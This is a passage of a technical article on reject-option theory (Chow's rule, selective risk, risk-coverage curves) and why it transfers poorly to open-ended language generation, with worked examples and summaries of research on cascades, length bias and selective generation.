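# Why reject-option theory transfers poorly to open-ended language generation

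## What the reject option assumes in classification

A reject option is a predictor's permission to give no prediction on an input, at a stated penalty or rate. The theory was developed for classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list: a digit from 0 to 9 for a mark on a cheque, or a diagnosis for a scan. A reject option lets a classifier pass a smudge on the cheque to a human clerk instead of having to pick a digit for it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, and mention medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as typical uses. Researchers are still applying the framework to new kinds of prediction. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, use it to decide which forecasts to withhold.

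A language model that answers every question will get some of them wrong, and its users would often be better off with "I don't know". Reject-option theory offers a provably optimal rule for when to answer and a standard way to measure what is lost by abstaining. But the proof and the measurements rest on assumptions about what an answer is, and open-ended text satisfies none of them as it stands. The assumptions are easiest to see in the derivation of the rule.

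### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and rejecting costs c, a number between 0 and 1. For an input x, write p(y | x) for the probability that y is the right label. A classifier that answers y is wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x), and with these prices that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable label, at an expected cost of 1 − max p(y | x). Rejecting costs c whatever the input. So answering is the better choice when

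1 − max p(y | x) ≤ c, or equivalently max p(y | x) ≥ 1 − c.

Chow's rule is to classify or reject each input, whichever has the lower expected loss, with either choice allowed if the two are equal. Following this rule on every input also minimizes the overall expected loss, because that loss is an average over inputs and a decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on another. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) presents an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection.

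For a digit classifier with c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five rejections. Under the rule, the classifier answers only when its largest class probability is at least 0.8.

| Input | Label probabilities | Expected cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean 7 | 7: 0.95; 1: 0.04; others: 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Answer "7" |
| A 3 with a nearly closed loop | 3: 0.82; 8: 0.10; others: 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Answer "3" |
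| A 4 or a 9 | 4: 0.55; 9: 0.43; others: 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Reject |

Over these three inputs, the rule has an average expected cost of about 0.14, compared with 0.23 for a classifier that always answers and 0.20 for one that always rejects. The rule's decisions depend on the rejection cost c as well as the probabilities. At c = 0.5, it would answer "4" on the last input too. At c = 0.9 or above, a ten-digit classifier would never have a reason to reject, because the largest of ten probabilities that sum to 1 cannot be below 0.1.

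*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the general version, in which different errors can carry different penalties. The loss ℓ(y, ŷ) is the penalty for answering ŷ when the right label is y. For each candidate ŷ, the classifier sums p(y | x) · ℓ(y, ŷ) over all labels y. It picks the candidate with the smallest sum, or rejects if that sum exceeds the penalty for rejecting. A clinic can use this form to penalise a missed tumour more than a false alarm. The calculation runs over the entire list of labels twice, once for the candidate answers and once for the possible correct labels.

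Choosing c, the penalty for rejection, is often the hard part. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ask the reader to imagine setting the penalty for an autopilot that hands over to the driver. A user can avoid choosing c by fixing an acceptable error rate and maximizing the number of answers, or by fixing the share of inputs to answer and minimizing errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same strategy as an explicit penalty, so a user who requires a 2% error rate implicitly sets a penalty for rejection. The strategy is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold, reject when it is above, and in some cases toss a weighted coin for inputs exactly at the threshold.

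### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener use the name selective classification for classification with a reject option, and they split the classifier into two parts. A function f produces a label for every input. A selection function g decides whether the label goes out, with g(x) = 1 for answering and g(x) = 0 for rejecting (their general definition also allows values in between, as probabilities of answering). Two quantities describe the pair. Coverage is the average of g(x), which is the share of inputs that receive an answer. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs alone:

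selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. For a neural network, the score is commonly the largest value in its softmax layer, the final step that turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. At full coverage, it gives the error rate of an ordinary classifier. Rejecting every input trivially gives zero risk, but El-Yaniv and Wiener show that when the learner has to choose from an infinite family of classifiers, no method can in general guarantee zero risk at any coverage above zero.

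In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a measure of how good a confidence score is. On a test set, the AURC is the average of the selective risks at all the thresholds. The example below uses five predictions. Each row sets the threshold at that row's confidence, so the classifier answers that input and all those above it.

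| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.91 | right | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.84 | wrong | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

The AURC is (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 5, or about 0.197. The risk falls from 0.33 to 0.25 as coverage rises from 60% to 80% because a right answer had a lower score than a wrong one. If those two scores were swapped, both errors would have the lowest scores and the AURC would drop to 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five predictions. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum and call the remainder, here 0.067, the excess AURC.

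The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives more weight to errors made with higher confidence. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites AURC as an average of the losses with weights that depend only on confidence rank. With five predictions, an error in the least confident one has weight 1/5, an error in the middle one has 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, and an error in the most confident one has 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, more than eleven times the weight of the first. Zhou and colleagues cite an objection from Traub and colleagues (2024), who argue that a metric confined to accepted predictions gives an incomplete picture and prefer to average the undetected errors over all predictions.

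On real data, the gain from rejecting can be large. Geifman and colleagues plot the curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. The network's error rate is about 29% when it labels every image and about 6% when it labels only the half with the highest softmax scores. If the scores had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, the network would have made no errors at 71% coverage.

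The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, contrast this with calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which depends on the numbers themselves. Squaring every confidence in the table of five would leave the AURC unchanged but would change what Chow's rule does. With c = 0.2, the rule answers the top three inputs, but squaring lowers the third input's confidence from 0.84 to 0.71, below the threshold of 0.8, so the rule rejects it. A score can therefore have an excellent AURC and still be useless for deciding whether to answer at a given value of c.

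Geifman and El-Yaniv use labelled data to set the rejection threshold. They take a trained classifier and labelled examples it was not trained on, then search for a threshold that keeps the true selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs, below a chosen target with high probability. To do this, they use a binomial bound computed from the errors among the accepted examples. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten categories, they set a target of 1% error and allowed a 0.1% chance of missing it. The resulting classifier answered 78.6% of new test images, with 0.92% error on those it answered.

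### The five assumptions

The derivation and the measurements use five properties of the problem.

1. There is a fixed set of labels. Franc and colleagues take a finite set as given, and so do Geifman and El-Yaniv. The classifier can then compare every candidate, find the largest probability and know that nothing lies outside the list. The list may change from one input to the next. Kamath and colleagues study questions whose answer is a stretch of words in an accompanying passage, and their candidates are all such stretches. A passage of 100 words has 5,050 of them, which is a long list but still one that a program can go through.

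2. Each input has one right label, and the loss detects it. In most of this literature the loss is 0 if the prediction equals the stored label and 1 if it does not, so checking an answer means comparing two symbols. The classifier may well be unsure which label is right, and the input may not even settle it. But the 0.55 and 0.43 on the third digit above are probabilities of rival answers. The writer meant a 4 or a 9, and if one is right the other is wrong. The probabilities of different labels compete for the same total for exactly this reason.

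3. The classifier has a probability for each label given the input. Chow's papers treat the case in which the underlying distributions are fully known, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note. Real classifiers estimate them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimates contain errors; separate thresholds for separate classes can do better. The trouble is worst on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejection for ambiguity, where the label is uncertain in itself, from rejection for novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. A true p(y | x) covers both cases, whereas an estimate may be confidently wrong in the novel one. Kamath and colleagues measured the damage on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. With the model's own largest probability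 as the score, their system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A second model, trained to predict the first one's mistakes, raised that to 56%, and a perfect ordering would have allowed 75%.

4. Rejecting has a constant price. This is the easiest of the five to relax. Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, observe that c may depend on the input and on the prediction. If it depends only on the input, and is known, the derivation goes through as before with the threshold 1 − c(x). The rule does need a price that someone can state in the same units as an error before the decision is made. A target error rate or a target coverage can replace it only because, under the other assumptions, each of them implies a threshold.

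5. The reject symbol lies outside the label set and has no content. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) writes it as a circled asterisk and adds it to the labels as one extra output. No input has the asterisk as its true label, so a rejection is never right or wrong, and it enters the accounts only as a cost c or as a loss of coverage. Kamath and colleagues draw a distinction that shows how much hangs on this. Some datasets contain questions that the passage does not answer, and there "no answer" is the correct response for any reader. A system that gives it has made a prediction, which can be false. Rejection in the sense of the theory concerns the system's own likely error: it should hold back where its answer would be wrong, even if the answer is there on the page for somebody else to find.

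### How a language model produces text

A language model builds a reply one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of complete replies. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the prompt and the text so far. This repeats until the procedure selects a marker that ends the text.

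The sequence probability of a finished text is the product of the probabilities that its tokens had when their turn came. For a prompt x and a text y made of tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities 0.70 and 0.98, then the end marker with probability 0.90. The sequence probability is 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.62, which is the chance that the model would write exactly this text and stop if it drew each token at random according to its probabilities.

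Each step alone looks much like the digit problem, with a fixed list of labels and a probability for each. But users need a decision about the whole text, and there are far too many possible texts to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Chow's set-up can still be written down for text almost unchanged, and Mohri and colleagues do this for models that turn one sequence of words into another. Their loss is 1 for a wrong text that the system returns and c for a text that it withholds. The system withholds a text if its score falls below a threshold, which they describe as perhaps the most common way to reject. The score can be the sequence probability. Formally, then, the whole text replaces the label, and the sequence probability replaces p(y | x).

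## What happens when the rule is applied to text unchanged

When a text replaces the label, the rule rejects answers that the model can get right, and it rejects more of them as they get longer.

### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model spreads its probability like this:

| Text | Sequence probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.45 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 |
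| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.20 |
| All wrong answers together | 0.10 |

With c = 0.2, Chow's rule accepts a text only if its probability is at least 0.8. The most probable text has 0.45, so the rule rejects, for a loss of 0.2. But 90% of the probability is on texts that give the right answer, so returning "Paris" would have an expected loss of only 0.1. The rule puts that loss at 0.55 because it counts the probability of "It's Paris" as probability that "Paris" is wrong. This way of counting was correct for the digit that was either a 4 or a 9, because the two labels could not both be right.

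A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" 0.45 and "Sydney" 0.45 when someone asks for the capital of Australia. The top score is the same as for "Paris", so any threshold that accepts "Paris" also accepts a guess between two cities. Because the scores rank the answers badly, the risk-coverage curve is worse, as is the decision at a particular c. Adding up the probabilities of texts with the same meaning would separate the two cases.

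Real models can spread their probability much more thinly than this. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. On held-out sentences similar to the training data, the 1,000 draws covered between 16% and 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. For 35.5% of the German sentences, all 1,000 English translations were different. On test sentences from other sources, all 1,000 were different for 86.8% of the Nepali sentences. In these cases, even the most probable translation almost certainly has a probability below 0.01, because a more probable one would have turned up at least twice in 1,000 draws. Chow's rule would therefore reject it even at c = 0.99. Some of the spread reflects ignorance, since the Nepali system had little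 training data, but the score cannot distinguish ignorance from a choice of wording.

### Short texts, long texts and the token that matters

Sequence probability falls with every token, because each factor in the product is below 1. Five tokens with probability 0.95 each give a sequence probability of 0.77, and forty give 0.13. To reach a sequence probability of 0.8, a 40-token text needs an average of about 0.994 per token.

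Much of the 5% of probability missing at each step may belong to other good ways of continuing the sentence. These alternatives lower the score at each step, so a long text can score low just because it could have been worded differently. The low score would be justified if the missing 5% were the chance of a mistake, since forty such chances add up.

The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The texts of 5 and 40 tokens then both score 0.95. But the mean can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In the last three rows below, the text contains a date with a probability of 0.20, and every other token has 0.99.

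| Text | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 tokens at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 tokens at 0.99 and the date | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99 and the date | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 99 tokens at 0.99 and the date | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.20 |

If the date can be written in only one way and the model's probabilities are sound, all three texts are wrong at least about 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 on the geometric mean rejects the shortest and accepts the other two. Padding the sentence with predictable words raises its score without making the date more likely to be right. The sequence probability is low for all three, but it is lower for the harmless 40-token text than for the two shorter texts with the date.

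### A direct test in cascades

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested both scores in cascades, pairs of models in which a small one answers first and passes difficult inputs to a larger one. Chow's rule carries over directly. In the version given in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024), the system keeps the small model's response unless its sequence probability is below 1 − α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that takes the place of c. A low score leads to a second attempt by the larger model instead of an abstention, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

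Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of turning token probabilities into a score:

- Chow-Sum adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. It ranks texts exactly as the sequence probability does.
- Chow-Average divides that sum by the number of tokens, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.
- Chow-Quantile sorts the token probabilities and takes the value at a chosen position. Quantile 0 is the least probable token, and quantile 0.8 is the value that 80% of the tokens fall below.

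They also trained a small neural network to decide when to defer, using many quantiles, Chow-Sum and Chow-Average as inputs. For tasks with right and wrong answers, each training example was labeled by whether the large model was right and the small one wrong. For translation, the network learned to predict the difference between the two models' outputs in BLEURT, an automatic metric that scores a text against a reference.

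The main experiments used FLAN-T5 Base as the small model and FLAN-T5 Large as the large one. Both date from 2022 and are very weak by 2026 standards. The tasks covered classification, question answering, reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation. For each score, Gupta and colleagues plotted output quality against the share of inputs deferred and reported the area under this deferral curve (AUC-DF), where higher is better. The table shows some of these results. The random deferral column is calculated from the percentage differences they report.

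| Task | Random | Chow-Sum | Chow-Average | Quantile 0 | Quantile 0.8 | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.631 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.398 | 0.409 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no passage) | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| TyDiQA, Indonesian questions | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
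| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.166 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| German to French | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.391 | 0.401 | 0.404 |
| English to French | 0.431 | 0.436 | 0.435 | 0.436 | 0.439 | 0.441 |
| French to English | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.619 |

Neither of the simple scores, Chow-Sum and Chow-Average, is reliable. On the 17 tasks for which Gupta and colleagues give figures, Chow-Sum beat Chow-Average on nine, lost on four and tied on four. Each did worse than random deferral on some tasks, and no single quantile worked on every task. The learned rule was best or tied for best on ten of the 17, but it must be trained on labelled examples from each task and both models' outputs on them. Chow's rule for a classifier with known probabilities needs no training.

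The French-to-English translations showed both length biases. The outputs with the lowest Chow-Sum scores were much longer than the rest, and those with the lowest Chow-Average scores were shorter. But FLAN-T5 Base's longest translations were often bad, because the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeating a phrase until the output ended. An ideal rule with access to the quality of both models' outputs also deferred longer translations more often, though less strongly than Chow-Sum did. Quantile 0 was good at detecting the loops and the unknown characters, because these tended to contain a token with a very low probability.

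On TriviaQA, Chow-Sum's score of 0.073 is 13% below random deferral, so it was worse than chance at picking out the questions on which the large model did better. But random deferral scores the average of the two models' accuracies, and that average was only about 8%. The questions that Chow-Sum scored lowest were probably too hard for the large model as well, and deferring them gained nothing. A system that could say "I don't know" would have done well to abstain on exactly those questions. The cascade result measures how well Chow-Sum predicts the benefit of asking a better model, not how well it predicts errors.

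### Newer models

The length effect persists in more recent models. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) reports the same scores for ten small models, eight of them from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with Llama 3.1 70B as the large model. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average log-probability per token on SQuAD answers (−0.121) as on French-to-English translations (−0.116). The summed log-probability averaged −0.68 for the answers and −2.92 for the translations, which correspond to sequence probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.05. For summaries of news articles the average sum was −21.2, a sequence probability of about six in ten billion. A threshold of 0.8 on sequence probability would reject nearly every summary, whatever its quality.

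In translation, Chow-Average did better than Chow-Sum for all ten models on two language pairs and for nine of the ten on French to English, where Gupta and colleagues had found the opposite. One possible reason is that newer models get stuck in loops less often, so length is a weaker sign of a bad translation. On the news summaries, Chow-Sum did worse than random deferral for four of the nine models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, though the gap was tiny for these two. Soiffer and colleagues measured summary quality by word overlap with a single reference summary, which they consider a noisy measure. Token scores worked best on TriviaQA, where answers are typically one to three tokens long. The best cascade based on them scored 0.774, against 0.730 for random deferral.

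None of these is a leading model of 2026. Soiffer and colleagues point out that the dominant commercial models can be used only through interfaces that hide the internals needed to compute such scores, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on them.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured length bias in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B by fitting a straight line to each confidence score as a function of output length. In translation, sequence probability fell with length and per-token averages rose, while quality hardly changed. Subtracting the fitted line from the score improved the ranking of translations and required no labelled data. But longer solutions to arithmetic problems were wrong more often, and longer summaries were slightly better, so for those tasks the correction needs labelled examples that show how quality varies with length.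 The corrected score is also no longer a probability, so it can rank texts but cannot be compared with 1 − c.

Researchers were still working around length bias in 2026. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) introduces an uncertainty measure based partly on sequence probabilities, and recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that normalising replaces the length bias with one that depends on how the vocabulary splits words into tokens. In its tests, "himself" takes two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns take one, which is enough to distort a comparison between sentences that differ only in the pronoun.

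### The most probable text can be a bad one

The problems so far concern the score, but Chow's rule also chooses the answer, which is the most probable label. A language model's most probable text is usually unknown because there are too many texts to check. Most translation systems use beam search, which extends a few promising partial texts in parallel and drops the others.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable translations under a model. Adding a token cannot raise a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once its probability fell below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a system that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty text. The most probable translations scored 2.1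 on BLEU, a word-overlap metric that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 30.3 for a beam search with ten partial texts. Beam search scored higher because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

Longer translations tend to be less probable because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one. An empty translation contains only the end marker. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping at once, the empty translation is more probable than one of 70 tokens at 0.9 each, which comes to about 0.0006. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still far too short. Dividing the score by length brought the lengths back to normal, but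 the best translations under that score were still slightly worse than those from ordinary beam search.

In Chow's scheme, an empty output is an ordinary answer with a tiny probability, not an abstention. The rule would select the empty output as its best candidate and then reject it for its low score, so both the prediction and its score would fail even when the model could easily produce a good translation.

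Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the empty translations to the model, but Eikema and Aziz attribute them to the decision rule. When Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from the model, the empty text appeared for between 3% and 33% of the sentences, and then only about once. The model assigned nearly all of its probability to other texts, and the random draws matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice. The most probable text has so little of the total probability that they call it "essentially arbitrary". They also observe that choosing it is best only if a translation gets full credit for matching the reference exactly and none otherwise. This is the classifier's assumption of one right label and a 0–1 loss, applied to entire sentences.

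In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida and Goyal (2023) found that the most probable text of a given length is more fluent and more on topic than the most probable text overall, which suggests that the search can work if known failures are excluded. But they also found degenerate optima in LLaMA-7B, a general language model much larger than the translation systems, so the problem isn't confined to translation. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) cite a growing body of research in which model probability doesn't reliably track human preferences.

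### Selective generation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "selective generation" for systems that withhold some of their texts, by analogy with selective prediction in classification. In the paper, a conditional language model takes an input text, such as an article, and writes another, such as a summary. The system predicts the quality of each output and abstains if the predicted quality is low. In practice, abstaining could mean hiding the text or switching off a summarization feature.

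Ren and colleagues had already dropped part of the classical set-up. They scored outputs for quality instead of marking them right or wrong, using human ratings from 1 to 5 for summaries and BLEURT for translations. They plotted average quality against the share of outputs withheld instead of using the risk-coverage curve, and they set no penalty for abstaining.

Ren and colleagues also found that token probabilities fail on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a summarizer on BBC articles and scored its outputs by perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On BBC articles, perplexity had a modest rank correlation of 0.256 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). On chat dialogues, the correlation fell to 0.068. For some CNN articles, the model produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. The researchers therefore added a second score,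 which measures how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from those of its training data. Combining the two scores raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.415 across familiar and unfamiliar inputs together.

Five proposals are intended to recover the trade-off between answering often and answering correctly. The first keeps the accept-or-reject decision but redefines what counts as a correct text. The second replaces the probability of a wording with the probability of a meaning. The third selects the text with the highest expected utility, so answers can be better or worse as well as right or wrong. The fourth evaluates each claim in a long answer separately, then removes the doubtful ones or makes them less specific. The fifth trains the model to abstain in its own words.

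## Proposal one: keep the accept-or-reject decision and redefine what counts as correct

Chow's rule compares the probability of an error with the penalty for rejecting, and its proof holds whether the error is a misread digit or a bad paragraph. If a person can judge whether a finished text is acceptable, each text again has exactly one correct label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. The first proposal keeps the rule and replaces the event "this is the right label" with the event "this text is acceptable".

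Mohri and colleagues note that nobody can list all the correct outputs for an input. Changing a good sentence from active to passive gives another good sentence, and a few such changes produce many good outputs, but a dataset contains only one or two of them. The usual way to train a classifier with a reject option is to train the predictor and the rejector together. This would require checking every output that a candidate predictor might produce, but the dataset lacks most of the correct outputs needed for comparison. Mohri and colleagues therefore fix the generator before training the rejector. The generator then produces one output per input, and a person can judge that output without knowing the other correct ones.

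### Chow's rule with a new event

Write f(x) for the text that the generator produces on input x, and η(x) for the probability that this text is acceptable. With the same prices as before, returning the text has an expected cost of 1 − η(x), and withholding it costs c. Returning it is the better choice when

1 − η(x) ≤ c, or equivalently η(x) ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule with η(x) in place of max p(y | x). With c = 0.2, the old version rejected "Paris" because that exact wording had a probability of only 0.45. If people accept 90% of the generator's outputs on similar questions, η is 0.9 and the new version returns "Paris" at an expected loss of 0.1, because the probability of "It's Paris" no longer counts against "Paris". On questions where the generator guesses between two cities and is wrong half the time, η is 0.5 and the rule withholds the guess.

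The new rule only decides whether to accept the output the generator has already chosen, whereas the old one also chose the best label. If the generator writes an empty translation of a sentence it could have translated well, even a perfect rejector can only withhold that output. The rule also needs η(x), which nobody knows, so the rejector has to learn it from labelled outputs.

### Learning the rejector from 2,000 labels

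The rejector is a second model that reads the input and the output together and produces a number r. The system returns the output if r is positive. Finding the r that minimizes the true cost is computationally intractable in general, so Mohri and colleagues minimize a smooth substitute:

e^{(α/2)(r − a)} + c · e^{−βr},

where a is +1 for an acceptable output and −1 for an unacceptable one. The first term grows with r and is much larger for unacceptable outputs: with α = 4 and r = 0, it is 7.4 for an unacceptable output and 0.14 for an acceptable one. The second term penalises withholding, in proportion to c. The two terms have to balance at the right point, which happens when

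2βc/α = c · e^{α/2} + (1 − c) · e^{−α/2}.

With this β, the r that minimizes the expected substitute loss is positive exactly when η(x) is above 1 − c. Training therefore takes the penalty for rejecting into account, and nobody has to choose a threshold afterwards. Mohri and colleagues also prove that if the substitute loss is within ε of its minimum, the true loss is within a constant times √ε of the lowest possible.

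Mohri and colleagues tested the method on decontextualization, the task of editing a sentence from a passage so that it keeps its meaning when it stands alone. They used mT5 XXL, a model from 2020, to generate the edits and labelled 2,000 of them themselves, some of which took several minutes each. They judged 1,019 edits correct and 220 wrong. The other 761 depended on the page title. In one of these, the model added a first name that appeared in the title but not in the passage, so the name was probably right but might have belonged to a relative.

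Mohri and colleagues counted the 761 title cases as acceptable because a Wikipedia title usually names the subject of the paragraph, though they warn that this would hold less well for novels. This choice gives the generator an error rate of 11.0%. Counting the cases as unacceptable would have raised it to 49%. The derivation works with either choice, but the resulting rejectors would behave very differently.

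The table compares the trained rejector with two alternatives. The first is a threshold on the generator's sequence probability. The second is a classifier trained on the same labels with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with a threshold chosen afterward.

| Method | Coverage | Error among returned edits |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% | 11.0% |
| Sequence probability, looser threshold | 90.7% | 10.1% |
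| Sequence probability, stricter threshold | 40.5% | 5.8% |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 64.4% | 5.1% |
| Rejection loss, c = 0.07 | 90.6% | 5.5% |
| Rejection loss, c = 0.05 | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Perfect ordering | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Mohri and colleagues report in their summary that, for c = 0.07, the error rate fell from 11.0% to 5.1% at 90.6% coverage. Their detailed results give 5.5% at that coverage and 5.1% at 88.1%. The two figures for 90.6% coverage differ by about two edits in a validation set of 500. Either way, withholding the 9% of edits that the trained rejector picked out halved the error rate, while withholding the 9% with the lowest sequence probability barely reduced it.

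The comparison with the cross-entropy classifier is less certain. Its threshold came from half of each validation set, which contained fewer than 30 wrong edits, and its coverage varied by about 10 percentage points between data splits. The trained rejector also fell well short of the ideal at stricter settings. With c = 0.02, its error rate was 1.7% at 44.8% coverage, whereas a perfect ordering would have allowed about 90% coverage.

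### Entailment as the definition of a right answer

The proof by Mohri and colleagues bounds how far the rejector is from the best possible one, but it doesn't bound the share of returned texts that will be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search does give such a bound for classifiers, but it requires calibration answers that are correctly marked right or wrong. For text, an exact comparison with the stored answer marks most good answers as wrong.

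*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces the comparison with textual entailment. One statement entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. An answer counts as correct if it entails the reference answer stored in the dataset. If the reference is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies", the answer "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" counts as correct, although the wording is different.

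The quantity to control is the false discovery rate under entailment, or FDR-E:

FDR-E = P(the answer does not entail the reference | the system did not say "I don't know").

The FDR-E is selective risk with a loss of 1 for every answer that fails to entail its reference. The user sets a target ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The method looks for a selection rule that returns as many answers as possible while keeping the FDR-E at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

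If people label every calibration answer, Geifman and El-Yaniv's search works almost unchanged. To save labels, Lee and colleagues also developed a version that needs people for only some of the answers:

1. The generator answers a large set of questions that have reference answers. People mark whether the answer entails the reference for some of them.
2. An entailment model, trained to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, scores every pair of answer and reference. The score is 1 minus the probability of a contradiction.
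3. The human labels serve to set a cut-off on this score by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out labelled data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate on similar new data. The guarantee here is that wrong answers above the cut-off make up at most a chosen share, ε_E, of the cases.
4. The cut-off then gives every unlabelled answer a pseudo-label, right or wrong.
5. The algorithm searches for a threshold on the generator's confidence at which an upper bound on the FDR-E stays within the target.

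The bound in the last step has to allow for mistakes in the pseudo-labels. Suppose the system returns 100 answers and the pseudo-labels mark 22 of them as wrong. If 4 of those 22 are really right, and 2 wrong answers have slipped through as right, the true number of wrong answers is 22 − 4 + 2 = 20. In general,

P(wrong) = P(marked wrong) − P(right but marked wrong) + P(wrong but marked right).

None of the three terms is known exactly, so Lee and colleagues bound each one. They compute an upper bound on the first from the pseudo-labelled answers and a lower bound on the second from the human-labelled ones. The third is at most ε_E by construction. They try several values of ε_E and keep the one that gives the smallest total. They then combine this total with a bound computed from the human labels alone, and divide δ among all the bounds so that the chance of any of them failing is at most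 δ. If no threshold meets the target, the algorithm returns the selection rule with the lowest bound it found and reports that bound.

### Exact match against entailment

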